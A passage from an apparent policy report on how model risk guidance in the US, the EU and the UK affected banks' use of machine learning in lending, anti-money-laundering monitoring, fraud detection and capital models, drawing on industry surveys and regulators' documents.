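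Banks were drawn to machine learning partly by pressure to comply with the guidance. *Model risk managers eye benefits of machine learning*, another Risk.net article, reported six years after the guidance came out that validation teams were struggling with their workload. Banks had earlier told the publication that the guidance had tripled the number of models they needed to validate. Lourenco Miranda, who ran model risk management for the Americas at Société Générale, supported using machine learning to build benchmarks and take over repetitive validation work. Natixis, a French bank, was already using it to pick out suspicious results among the more than 3 million calculations that its stress-testing models produced each night. *Banks tout machine learning amid regulatory concerns*, also from Risk.net, reported that banks were building machine learning challenger models and had cut the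 time and resources they spent on complying with the guidance.

Other bankers were unconvinced. The head of model risk at one international bank told Risk.net that "we are not there yet" because banks' risk systems were too hard to change. Consultants and some bankers feared that supervisors distrusted models that banks could not explain, although a risk analyst at Credit Suisse thought this fear was exaggerated.

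This is the best evidence from consumer lenders and their peers that the guidance created demand for machine learning as well as obstacles to it. It consists mostly of what bankers and consultants told a trade publication, and several of the examples come from trading and stress testing rather than consumer credit. It is also unclear how often this work led to machine learning in the main models. The head of risk analytics at a second international bank said the team there used it to group data and calibrate primary models, including those for the Federal Reserve's stress tests. But none of the bankers in the 2017 article described a challenger that had replaced the model it was checking.

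## Money-laundering alerts and fraud detection: two uses in the same banks

Comparing two uses of machine learning within the same bank avoids most of the differences between banks and online lenders. Banks search their payment records for both money laundering and fraud, which are rare offences committed by people trying to stay hidden. The guidance covered models for both. Yet banks used machine learning more extensively in fraud detection, while their trade groups complained that validation was delaying their systems for detecting money laundering.

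### How transaction monitoring works

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require US banks to watch for suspicious activity and report it to the government. No bank has the staff to read every payment, so software checks payments against fixed rules. One rule might raise an alert when a customer deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 in cash three times in a week. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals often split their deposits to stay below that amount. For each alert, an analyst reviews the customer's history and either closes the alert or sends it for investigation. If the investigator finds the activity suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report.

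That rule will also catch restaurants that deposit their takings every other day. Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alerts, because few customers launder money. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers, and its rules flag 80% of the launderers and only 2% of everyone else. The analysts get 800 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones, so fewer than 4% of alerts are correct.

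In a survey for the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large US banks reported about 16 million alerts in 2017 and more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one report for every 25 alerts. The institute, a trade group for large banks, wanted to show that the system was wasteful, but the ratio is close to the one expected from the arithmetic.

A learned model combines many facts about a customer, such as the timing of payments, the people on the other side of them, and the behaviour of similar customers. Developers can train it on past alerts, using the analysts' decisions as the right answers, or have it group similar customers without those answers and flag those who fit no group. If the model in the example caught the same 800 launderers but flagged only 1% of honest customers, analysts would have 9,990 fewer false alerts to review.

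The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms, surveyed 54 banks and five insurers for *Machine Learning in Anti-Money Laundering* (2018). Of these firms, 35% said they were using machine learning against money laundering and 34% said they were running pilots. Some used a machine-learning model to filter out false alerts from their existing rules, while others used one for the monitoring itself. Staff still made the final decisions. The IIF reported that some firms had cut false alerts considerably, but its public summary gave no average reduction. The IIF also cautioned that more unusual behaviour would not necessarily mean more money laundering.

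### How long did validation take?

Banks complained that every change to a monitoring system had to go through a validation process designed for other kinds of models. In April 2021, the agencies asked about reports of "substantial delays" and invited examples.

The American Bankers Association (2021) gave the most specific answer, writing that examiners often required a bank to run a new system alongside the old one and analyse the differences, which could take six to twelve months or longer. The association suggested testing new systems on historical data instead. The six-to-twelve-month figure applies to whole new systems, so it doesn't show how long a bank had to wait to change a threshold.

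Some bankers described considerable delays in introducing new monitoring rules unless they obtained a waiver, but one regional bank said its validators worked fast enough to avoid delays. Several bankers said they postponed or dropped changes when they were unsure whether the changes would count as material. The association collected these accounts in discussions with bankers and did not say how many took part.

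The Bank Policy Institute (2021) also reported substantial delays but did not say how long they were. It attributed them to testing, paperwork and the time needed to teach validators about the systems. The delays arose at members that counted many monitoring tools as models and usually validated them before use. Other members counted far fewer tools as models or put some into use sooner. All members were under the same guidance, so part of the delay came from the banks' own policies, although members said examiners' feedback had often led to those policies.

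According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025), the institute later told the White House that applying the guidance to generative or adaptive AI had delayed new or updated tools by up to nine months. That figure covers AI tools in general, not monitoring systems specifically. The institute's earlier survey of 19 banks had a clear sample, but its main findings concern staff, spending and alerts.

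None of these sources measured how long banks usually waited to change a monitoring system, so the evidence does not support a typical figure of six, nine or twelve months. Long delays at some banks are plausible, since many bankers described them and the agencies took them seriously enough to ask about them.

It is also unclear how much of the extra work was useful. The American Bankers Association wrote that none of the bankers knew of a case in which the additional reviews had found a problem or improved risk management. One bank's examiners expected it to validate each of about 60 monitoring rules separately. The Bank Policy Institute's members said they had spent heavily on documenting whether their sanctions filters caught unrealistic spellings such as "N0Rth K0Re@". But the American Bankers Association also called the guidance helpful and asked the agencies not to change it. Bankers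 in model risk management liked it, and the complaints came mainly from compliance staff who had to apply it to alerts.

### Three responses from supervisors

On 3 December 2018, the banking agencies and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, issued a joint statement encouraging banks to try new methods responsibly. They wrote that a failed pilot should not by itself expose a bank to supervisory criticism. The Bank Policy Institute later credited the statement with prompting some banks to start exploring machine learning for monitoring. But about a third of the firms in the IIF's survey were already using it two months before the statement. The IIF's sample was global, so American banks may have started later.

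Uncertainty remained despite the encouragement. About two years later, the Risk.net article *Banks face explainability challenges for AML models* described early success with pilots, but also fears that supervisors were about to change direction.

The second response, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), published on 9 April, dealt directly with the 2011 guidance. The agencies reminded banks that the guidance lacked the force of law and left each bank to decide which of its monitoring systems were models. A simple tool that flags cash transactions above a set value probably did not count as a model. Banks could make less important changes without revalidating the model, or revalidate only the affected components. The agencies also accepted that monitoring models might need quick changes and that banks often could not compare alerts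 with known outcomes.

A bank that stopped calling its automated monitoring system a model would have to do much of the same work anyway. The agencies still considered it prudent to have such a system independently validated, and banks had to arrange independent testing of their compliance programmes in any case.

Still, the agencies' statement clarified their views without setting new expectations, so if uncertainty about examiners was the main obstacle, adoption should have jumped afterwards. Both trade groups welcomed the statement, but the American Bankers Association wanted examples of material changes, and the Bank Policy Institute wanted training for examiners because it feared that examiners would not change their approach.

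Later surveys cannot show whether adoption rose sharply. In 2025, the software company SAS reported that 18% of 850 anti-money-laundering specialists had AI or machine learning in production. This is about half the share in the IIF's 2018 survey, but the difference probably doesn't reflect a fall in adoption, because SAS surveyed individual members of a professional association and the IIF surveyed institutions.

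The agencies withdrew the 2021 statement in April 2026, when they replaced the 2011 guidance. The new definition of a model leaves out deterministic rules, so the consulting firm Stout has told banks that basic alert thresholds may no longer need full model risk management. A machine-learning model that scores customers probably still needs it. Banks may find it easier to adjust their old rules, but they also have a new reason to keep those rules rather than replace them with machine learning.

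### Fraud detection went further

Card issuers were using neural networks to detect fraud in the 1990s, before the 2011 guidance. In the Risk Management Association's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), 73% of the firms surveyed in 2022 said they used AI or machine learning, and fraud detection came first on the list of uses.

Chartis Research surveyed 125 banks, credit unions and digital banks around the world for *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025). About a third of these firms had AI in regular operation for fraud prevention, compared with just over a fifth for money-laundering monitoring. All 125 used AI for fraud in some way, while 26% either did not use it for money-laundering monitoring or left its use to individual staff.

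Fraud detection leads in regular use by only a little over ten percentage points, or about 14 institutions. Nearly equal shares report machine learning in fraud prevention (66%) and monitoring (65%). The difference seems to be in how many firms have moved from trials to regular use. Hawk, which sells AI for detecting financial crime, appears on the report's cover, and many of the respondents are outside the United States.

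The use of machine learning against fraud began before 2011, so the guidance cannot have caused all of fraud detection's lead over money-laundering monitoring. The guidance may still have made it harder for monitoring to catch up.

### Why fraud came first

Fraud costs banks money directly. If a better model stops 1,000 more fraudulent payments of $500 each that the bank would have had to refund, the bank saves $500,000. Catching another money launderer doesn't save the bank a refund, and it may lose the bank a profitable customer.

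But banks could also save money by improving their money-laundering monitoring. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act and related rules. That is $150 for each of their 16 million alerts, though this overstates the cost per alert because the money also paid for other work. At $150 each, cutting alerts by a quarter would save the group $600 million a year. Direct losses help explain why banks started with fraud, but not why monitoring should face slower reviews. The institute argued that errors in monitoring models usually matter less to a bank's finances than errors in its other models. Under the 2011 guidance, that would be a reason for lighter review.

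The speed of feedback is a better explanation. A customer who sees an unfamiliar card payment usually complains within weeks, and the bank can then check whether its model flagged the payment. Some scams go unreported, and when the bank blocks a payment, it may not learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Still, the bank soon has thousands of reasonably reliable outcomes for training and testing the model.

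Banks seldom get such answers about money laundering. Among banks in the 2017 survey that kept records, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports. The other reports may still have been useful, because an investigator can use a report without telling the bank that filed it. In the survey behind the GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

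Without known outcomes, developers train a monitoring model mainly on analysts' past decisions. If the analysts have always overlooked one kind of laundering, the model will probably learn to overlook it too, and a test against their decisions will score these misses as correct. Running two systems side by side has the same weakness. If the old rules and a new model each flag 1,000 customers but agree on only 600, they disagree about 800. In fraud detection, the bank can wait for complaints to see which system was right about those customers, but for money laundering, analysts have to investigate them, and their conclusions are still only opinions. The Bank Policy Institute made a similar objection to benchmark models, writing that banks would struggle to decide which tool was "more right".

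The institute also argued that monitoring systems need faster updates than most other models because criminals change their methods. Fraud models need frequent updates for the same reason. Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Report* includes a warning that they can lose much of their accuracy within months as offenders adapt. The need for frequent updates therefore does little to explain why banks made less progress in monitoring.

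Legal duties are another reason for caution. Missing a fraudulent payment usually leaves a bank with a loss it can measure, but if it misses money laundering, the government may accuse it of failing to report suspicious activity or of running an inadequate compliance programme. According to the consulting firm Ankura, 2025 was the first year in two decades without a headline money-laundering penalty for a major US bank.

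This threat makes it risky to remove alerts, even bad ones. Members of the Bank Policy Institute said they struggled to turn off rules that had led to very few reports, because examiners might worry about missed cases. A machine-learning model that adds alerts is therefore easier to defend than one that removes them, although the main saving comes from removing them. The two uses differ legally only in degree, since banks must also file suspicious activity reports about many frauds. In a separate survey, the institute notes that business lines outside the money-laundering compliance group typically handle reports that concern only fraud. The people who choose a fraud model may therefore be less worried about a compliance examination.

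Some evidence suggests that examiners treated monitoring strictly. Greg Baer, then head of a bank trade group, argued for reform before the Senate in 2018 (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). He said examiners judged large banks on their procedures and on measures such as the number of alerts, without knowing whether the banks had helped to catch criminals. In 2021, some of the Bank Policy Institute's members said examiners had told them to apply the guidance "to the letter". Bankers also told the American Bankers Association that examiners disagreed about which systems were models, both between agencies and between teams in the same agency.

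However, we would need similar evidence about fraud detection to show that examiners treated the two uses differently. The 2021 request for information covered money laundering and sanctions, so the trade groups had little reason to describe how examiners handled fraud models. Fraud teams may have had the same complaints. Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, argues that compliance problems have also limited AI in fraud detection, but provides no adoption data for comparison.

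Firms also face obstacles that have little to do with validation. In the Chartis survey, 60% ranked a lack of expertise or resources as their main business problem, and 64% put regulatory concerns second. The main technical problem was poor or limited training data. Data may be a particular problem in detecting money laundering because criminals can spread their payments across several banks, each of which sees only part of the pattern. The IIF suggested in 2018 that restrictions on sharing such data might be the biggest challenge.

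### The same requirement can take longer to meet

A rule that applies equally to two uses cannot by itself explain why banks adopted machine learning faster in one of them. But the guidance could have slowed both uses, and comparing them would not reveal the slowdown they shared. A requirement can also apply equally to two uses but be much harder to meet for one of them.

Suppose validators want 200 confirmed cases before they approve a new model. A fraud pilot that produces 100 a month would give them enough in two months. A monitoring pilot might produce 50 suspicious activity reports a month. If the bank treated a follow-up from law enforcement as confirmation, the 4% rate would give it two confirmed cases a month, and the validators would wait more than eight years. In practice, they would have to accept the analysts' opinions instead, which makes approval depend more on judgement and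 on what an examiner will accept.

Legal risk adds to this difficulty. A bank with uncertain evidence for a new fraud model might still try it if the worst likely result were a few weeks of higher losses. It has less reason to try a new money-laundering model, because a missed case could lead to a penalty. Slow feedback and legal risk probably explain more of the gap than the wording of the guidance does, although no study has measured them separately.

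If that is right, looser validation rules would help monitoring less than the banks hoped, because developers would still not know which alerts were correct. The IIF recommended that governments tell banks more about what happens to their reports. The Bank Policy Institute agreed that this could help banks calibrate their systems, but thought it "inconceivable" that they would ever get enough feedback on every report. Feedback on even a random sample would let validators test a model against something better than analysts' past decisions.

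## Capital models in Europe: when the supervisor must approve first

Under the 2011 guidance, US banks could start using most lending and monitoring models once their own validators were satisfied. European banks need their supervisor's permission before they use a model to set their capital requirements, and again before they change it materially. The same banks also run lending and fraud models that need no permission, so comparing the two groups of models could show whether machine learning spread more slowly where approval had to come first.

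### How a bank's estimates set its capital

A bank funds part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before they reach depositors. Riskier loans require more capital. To calculate the amount, a bank can apply standard risk weights set by law or, with its supervisor's permission, use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which it puts its own estimates into a formula that regulators wrote.

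The two main estimates are the probability of default (PD) and the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of a loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. For home loans, the capital required per euro lent is

$$K=\text{LGD}\times\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD})+\sqrt{R}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)-\text{PD}\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $R$ measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and regulators set it at 0.15. The first term in the brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The formula then subtracts the PD because provisions and income should cover ordinary losses.

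Suppose a bank has €1 billion of home loans, an LGD of 20%, and a model that assigns every borrower a PD of 2%. The formula requires €31.3 million of capital. A more accurate model assigns half of the loans a PD of 1% and the other half 3%. The requirement falls by about 4%, to €29.9 million, although the loans and the expected number of defaults are the same. It falls because $K$ rises less steeply as the PD increases, so separating safe borrowers from risky ones lowers the total. A more accurate model can therefore lower a bank's capital requirement without predicting fewer defaults.

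### What needs permission

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its *ECB guide to internal models* (2025) cites the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, under which a bank needs the ECB's permission to use an internal model for credit risk. (The very largest US banks also needed approval for their own capital models, under rules separate from the 2011 guidance.)

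Approval brings delays that a bank cannot shorten by hiring more validators. According to the consulting firm Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a bank needs three years of prior use to get IRB approval, and it may submit a model only after fixing the deficiencies it has found. The ECB's review takes additional time. Once the ECB permits a material change, the bank normally has three months to put it into use.

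The rules on model changes matter most for machine learning. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, explains in *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023) that a change is material if it significantly alters the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across risk grades. A bank may not split a large change into several small ones to avoid review. A bank that refitted a boosted-tree model every month would have to assess each new version and get permission for any that reordered many borrowers. The EBA sees little need for such frequent updates because credit risk, unlike market risk, should not change quickly.

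Banks can let a challenger model retrain itself as often as they like, provided the approved model stays the same. European rules therefore give them much the same reason as the US guidance did to use machine learning to check a model rather than replace it.

The regulation also restricts what a capital model can look like. EBA's *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) goes through the articles that cause difficulty:

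- The bank must document the theory and assumptions behind the model, and its estimates must be plausible and intuitive.
- Staff must complement the model with their own judgement, which is hard if they cannot tell what it has already taken into account.
- PD estimates must reflect long-run default rates, with at least five years of history from at least one data source. New kinds of data may not go back that far.
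- Senior managers must have a general understanding of the rating system.

Other articles of the regulation favour machine learning because they require a model to distinguish well between good and bad borrowers and to take account of all relevant information.

Finally, the "use test" requires a bank to give the ratings behind its capital figure an essential role in its own lending decisions and risk management. The test is meant to stop banks from building models they don't believe in just to reduce their capital. It also means the strict rules for capital models can affect lending models, and the EBA warned that this might hamper the introduction of machine learning in banks.

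### What banks told the European Banking Authority

In 2021 the EBA wrote that IRB models did not differ materially from those of 15 to 20 years earlier. It cited a 2019 Institute of International Finance report on credit risk, in which banks used machine learning most often for credit decisions and pricing, and avoided it for capital, stress testing and provisions. The EBA compared that report with the 2018 edition and concluded that banks had deliberately moved machine learning away from regulatory uses.

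Banks blamed uncertainty for much of this. One of their main complaints in the 2019 report was that supervisors did not understand the models and might not approve them. National supervisors had also given conflicting guidance, according to WatersTechnology's *EBA to consult on banks' machine learning use*. AFME, a trade group for banks in Europe's capital markets, said in its reply to the EBA that uncertainty about supervisory expectations was one of the main challenges. The German banking associations' joint committee, GBIC, disputed the premise that machine learning was inherently more complex than traditional methods and said its complexity depended on the application.

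The EBA's 2023 follow-up drew on only 14 responses, eight of them from associations. It described machine learning in capital models as being at an early stage. It often grouped banks that used a technique with banks that only planned to, so the responses are better evidence of where banks saw a role for machine learning than of how many had adopted it.

Most of that role was in estimating the PD, specifically in ranking borrowers by risk. Banks used random forests (which average many decision trees) and boosted trees to choose variables, and clustering methods to set the boundaries between score ranges. They used machine learning less in the next step, which assigns a default rate to each grade. One respondent suggested that this was because a bank can rank borrowers using a few recent years of data but must calibrate the grades to long-run averages.

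Some respondents also used or planned to use machine learning for challenger models. Only a few mentioned valuing collateral such as houses this way, but supervisors in several countries thought the practice was more common than the responses indicated and knew of projects that banks were already implementing. The low reported use may partly reflect who responded.

The respondents named four main obstacles. One was overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its development data. This is particularly hard to avoid for loans to large companies or governments, which rarely default. Banks also lacked people with the right skills, which one association considered the greatest challenge in development. They struggled to balance accuracy against explainability, although many used Shapley values to explain their models. They were also unsure which model changes needed approval. Only this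 last obstacle comes from the prior approval requirement, and a US bank validating a lending model could also face the other three.

### What the European Central Bank now expects

The ECB revised its guide to internal models in July 2025 and added a section of about twelve pages on machine learning. The ECB (2025) said in its FAQ that the industry had asked for this clarification. The section applies to models of credit, market and counterparty risk.

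According to Management Solutions' summary, the ECB's expectations depend on how complex the technique is and what it does, so a tool that cleans data faces less scrutiny than one that ranks borrowers. A bank has to justify a model's complexity. It should record details such as the random seed and the order of the data so that others can reproduce the model. Validators should test whether the results depend heavily on randomness in training, and examine performance on data from a different period. They should also assess the explanation tools at least once a year. Complex models will typically get a detailed internal audit.

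These expectations are stricter and more specific than anything in the 2011 US guidance, but they give banks a clearer idea of what the supervisor will approve. The ECB (2026) published the current version of the guide on 26 June, removing material on an unrelated estimate and leaving the expectations on machine learning unchanged.

If uncertainty was the main obstacle, banks should now submit more machine learning models for approval. It is too early to see a rise, because models take a long time to build and get approved. The ECB is also encouraging banks to simplify their sometimes highly complex sets of capital models and to use less sophisticated approaches for some loans. A bank that gives up its internal model for a group of loans has no reason to apply machine learning to them, so submissions could stay low even if the guide has removed much of the uncertainty.

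### How much capital could machine learning save?

Alonso and Carbó (2021), economists at the Bank of Spain, estimated what banks would gain if supervisors approved such models. Their paper, *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, uses anonymised data on nearly 75,000 loans from a major Spanish bank. It compares an ordinary logistic regression with five other models: Lasso (a regression that shrinks or drops weak variables), a single decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (a boosted-tree program), and a deep neural network.

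The machine learning models, particularly XGBoost, predicted default better than the ordinary regression. The neural network's results showed that more complexity did not always help. The economists also varied the number of loans and variables to test whether machine learning did better only because it could use more data, and found that it still had an advantage that came from the method itself.

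To estimate the effect on capital, Alonso and Carbó trained Lasso and XGBoost on about 60,000 loans and used each model to predict the probability of default of the other 15,000. They sorted each model's predictions into 50 groups of about 300 loans, then merged groups into grades until the loans within each grade were similar and the grades differed from each other, as a supervisor would want. This produced six grades for Lasso and eight for XGBoost. They then applied the capital formula to each grade and found that a bank using XGBoost would need 12.4% to 17% less capital than one using Lasso, depending on the type of loan.

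The saving came from the same property of the formula as in the home loan example. Lasso gave a disproportionate number of loans a PD of around 1.5%, whereas XGBoost differentiated more between them. For a bank that needed €1 billion of capital for such loans, the saving would be between €124 million and €170 million, and even half of that would easily pay for a validation team. The estimate is based on one bank's loans and assumes that the supervisor would accept XGBoost without requiring constraints that reduce its accuracy.

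### Adjusting the gain for model risk

A supervisor may reasonably accept a less accurate model that is easier to check. In 2022 the same two economists proposed a way to weigh accuracy against the difficulty of checking a model. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez, in *Measuring the model risk-adjusted performance of machine learning algorithms*, identified 13 risk factors and sorted them into three categories: statistics, technology and market conduct, which includes bias and explainability. They gave each model a score from 1 to 5 in each category, and calculated its risk as

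$$\text{risk}_{m,j}=\sum_{i} H_{i,j}\,Z_{i,m}$$

where $Z_{i,m}$ is the score of model $m$ in category $i$, and $H_{i,j}$ is the weight of that category when a bank uses the model for purpose $j$. They took the weights from regulatory documents by counting how often terms from each category appeared. For capital, statistics had a weight of 7.9, technology 2.5 and market conduct 3.75. For credit scoring, the weights were 6.41, 3.09 and 5.13.

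Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez tested the method on a public set of 120,000 loans. XGBoost scored 2 in every category, so its risk for capital was $2\times(7.9+2.5+3.75)=28.3$, twice that of Lasso, which scored 1 in each. XGBoost's area under the curve was 0.853, against 0.800 for the ordinary regression and 0.802 for Lasso. The random forest reached 0.842 at a higher risk of 38.7. The neural network had the highest risk and an area under the curve of 0.817. They concluded that XGBoost offered the best balance between predictive performance and risk.

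The gain of 0.053 over the regression is about three times what Zhao and Cochran found with US credit bureau data, probably because their regression followed bank practice more closely. The risk scores are also rough. The economists scored market conduct by the seconds needed to compute Shapley values, 8 for XGBoost and 2,000 for the neural network, but faster computation makes an explanation more practical, not more correct. Word counts measure how much attention regulators pay to a subject, which may differ from how hard their rules are to meet.

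With these weights, XGBoost had a risk of 28.3 for capital and 29.3 for credit scoring, so by this measure the two uses should be about equally difficult. Yet banks used machine learning much more in credit scoring. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez suggested that the heavier statistical requirements for capital were the barrier. Prior approval could also explain the difference, but their method could not detect its effect because it counts a rule the same whether a bank applies it alone or waits for a supervisor to do so.

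### Should capital models change slowly?

Banks can't adopt these models quickly, which may be a good thing. A bank that approves an overly optimistic lending model loses money on bad loans. If it approves an overly optimistic capital model, it can pay more to its shareholders for years, and depositors or taxpayers may bear the losses in a crisis. Checking the model against outcomes provides little protection, since nobody can back-test an estimate of the worst year in a thousand.

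Machine learning makes this conflict of interest harder to control. Suppose a bank builds ten models that predict about equally well, and the errors in their capital estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5% of the correct figure. If the bank submits the model with the lowest requirement, that model will on average set capital nearly 8% too low. A developer can produce ten boosted-tree models by changing a few settings, which is much faster than building ten regressions by hand. A reviewer outside the bank, who gains nothing from a low figure, is a sensible safeguard, as are the ECB's expectations about recording seeds and testing for randomness.

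Another reason for caution is the EBA's warning that machine learning might make ratings follow current economic conditions more closely. Capital requirements could then jump just as a recession began, when banks have the most difficulty raising capital.

But slow approval also delays models that would correct an underestimate of risk. In the Spanish data, Lasso overestimated defaults in some groups and underestimated them in others, so keeping a simple model is not always the cautious choice. EU law now also limits the capital savings directly through an output floor, which restricts how far a bank's modelled requirement can fall below the requirement under standard risk weights. The floor gives supervisors less reason to hold back a more accurate model only because it lowers the bank's capital requirement.

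The argument for caution is therefore strong for the capital figure itself, but weaker where the use test extends that caution to lending decisions, because the bank bears most of the losses when a model leads to bad lending decisions.

### Did approval hold machine learning back?

The EBA reported in 2023 that banks mainly used machine learning for fraud detection, money-laundering controls, customer profiling and payment monitoring. Within credit risk, they mainly used it to decide on loans. Most still calculated capital with some form of regression.

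| Use | Does the supervisor approve the model first? | Reported use of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and payment monitoring | No | Among the main uses |
| Lending decisions | No, but the use test links them to capital models | The main use within credit risk |
| Loan-loss provisions | No | Banks avoided it in 2019 |
| Capital requirements | Yes | Limited, mostly in support of traditional models |

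Banks' lower uptake of machine learning in capital models than in lending fits the view that the need for approval slowed adoption. Both uses predict default, often for the same borrowers, so the technology should suit them about equally well. Banks also had a strong incentive to use it in capital models, because it could reduce the capital they had to hold, so the low uptake suggests that they faced serious obstacles.

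Provisions, the amounts a bank sets aside in its accounts for expected losses, complicate this explanation. The models behind them don't need a supervisor's prior approval, and Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez found that regulatory documents put less emphasis on model risk for provisions than for capital or credit scoring. Yet according to the 2019 survey, banks avoided machine learning for provisions too. The approval requirement may still have had an indirect effect, because many banks base their provisions on the same PD estimates as their capital. Or banks may have been reluctant to use opaque models for any figure they had to defend to auditors and supervisors, whether or not the model needed approval.

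Prior approval probably slowed the adoption of machine learning in capital models, especially models that need frequent updates. But the regulation also requires intuitive estimates and long data histories, and because European banks face all of these requirements together, the separate effect of prior approval is unknown. A country that kept the same standards but let banks approve their own capital models would provide a cleaner test.

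### The AI Act came later

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, is a less likely cause. It classes AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). Duties for developers and users of these systems will include documentation, human oversight and testing for bias. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

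Banks were already avoiding machine learning in capital models in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Some may have held back since the proposal in anticipation of the Act, but it applies most directly to lending, where machine learning is more common. If the Act discourages banks from using machine learning, it should narrow the gap in use between lending and capital models.

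Commenting on the draft in 2023, the EBA argued that the Act should cover models only when a bank uses them to grant credit. The Act would then affect capital models through the use test. The EBA found that most of the Act's requirements were consistent with banking law or would be met by complying with it. It was less sure about bias testing and human oversight, which might affect how a model performs. A bank that changed its lending model to reduce bias might want to make the same change to its capital model, and would need the ECB's permission if the change was material.

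The Act's high-risk category covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies. Researchers could therefore compare how much capital models for consumer loans and for corporate loans change after December 2027. Both need approval, but only the consumer models would be exposed to the Act, through the use test. Comparing the changes would be more useful than comparing the models directly, because corporate loans default less often and so provide less data for machine learning.

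## The United Kingdom: four surveys before and after a new rule

In May 2024, the United Kingdom brought in expectations much like the 2011 US guidance. Many of its banks and insurers were already using machine learning by then. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, surveyed firms about the technology in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The share using AI was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, so adoption kept rising after the new expectations took effect. It is much harder to tell whether the expectations sped up or slowed adoption.

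### What the principles ask of banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *Model risk management principles for banks*, usually known as SS1/23, on 17 May 2023. The principles took effect a year later. Like the US guidance, they state what supervisors expect and are not binding law.

The principles cover UK banks, building societies and the larger investment firms, but only those with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A bank with that permission has to apply them to all its models, including those for lending, fraud and marketing. The principles do not cover insurers, credit unions or UK branches of foreign banks.

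The PRA originally proposed to cover every bank. It narrowed the scope for the time being because it had not yet settled its definition of the small banks that would get simpler rules, as it explained in *PS6/23* (2023), its response to comments on the draft. Many smaller banks therefore fell outside the principles for a reason unrelated to AI.

The five principles are:

- **Identification and classification.** A bank adopts the PRA's definition of a model, keeps an inventory, and ranks each model by materiality and complexity.
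- **Governance.** The board decides how much model risk the bank will accept, and at least one named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework.
- **Development, implementation and use.** Developers test the data, design and results, and document them well enough for an outside expert to reproduce the model.
- **Independent validation.** Validators report to different managers from the developers, and they review models again at intervals after launch.
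- **Mitigants.** The bank has procedures for restricting or adjusting models that perform badly, and someone independent reviews the adjustments.

Most of this would be familiar to an American validator, but the UK definition of a model is wider. The US guidance covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, while the PRA also includes methods with qualitative output. Several banks asked about the change, and the PRA replied that it wanted to include AI such as systems that recommend products to customers. A program that drafts letters probably counts as a model in the UK, though its status under the US definition was unclear.

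The rule has no separate principle for AI. When a bank ranks a model's complexity, it may consider unstructured data, possible bias, and how easily people can understand or predict the model's behaviour.

The PRA also deals with models that retrain themselves. Suppose a model retrains every night, and each time its average predicted default rate falls by 0.02 percentage points. Each change is too small to investigate, but after 100 nights the prediction has fallen by two percentage points and nobody has tested the result. The PRA expects banks to catch this by checking the model's outputs from before and after the accumulated change against actual outcomes.

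Of the 26 organisations that commented on the draft, 11 answered a question about whether the principles were sufficient for AI. These respondents broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient, although some wanted more help with explainability and with models that change frequently.

### What the four surveys counted

| Year | Responses | Technology counted | Share of firms using it | Leading constraints |
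|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106 of 287 firms | Machine learning in live use | Two-thirds | Old computer systems, limited data |
| 2022 | 71 of 168 firms | Machine learning, excluding simple linear regression | 58% | Old computer systems, difficulty of integration |
| 2024 | 118 firms | AI, broadly defined | 75% | Data protection, safety and robustness, skills |
| 2026 | 196 firms, 105 of them in full | AI, including generative and agentic systems | 86% | For vendors' AI: information security and resilience |

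The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019) describes machine learning as common but limited in use. The median firm used it in two areas of its business, and 44% of reported applications had not gone live. Firms used it most often against money laundering and fraud, and in dealings with customers.

The Bank of England and FCA's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reports that firms had put 79% of their applications into wide use. Customer engagement accounted for 28% of applications, risk management for 23% and credit for 9%. The regulators did not ask about materiality that year, but firms described 14% of applications as critical to a business area. The share was 42% at non-bank lenders and 12% at banks. This resembles the American pattern, in which online lenders relied on machine learning earlier than banks did. However, only five non-bank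 lenders in the sample used machine learning, and a firm that mainly lends is more likely to regard any lending model as critical.

In 2024 the regulators asked about AI in general, which they defined as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that boosted trees were the most common type of model, at 32% of uses. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17%. Operations and IT had the most uses of any business area, at 22%, followed by retail banking at 11%. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. High ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking.

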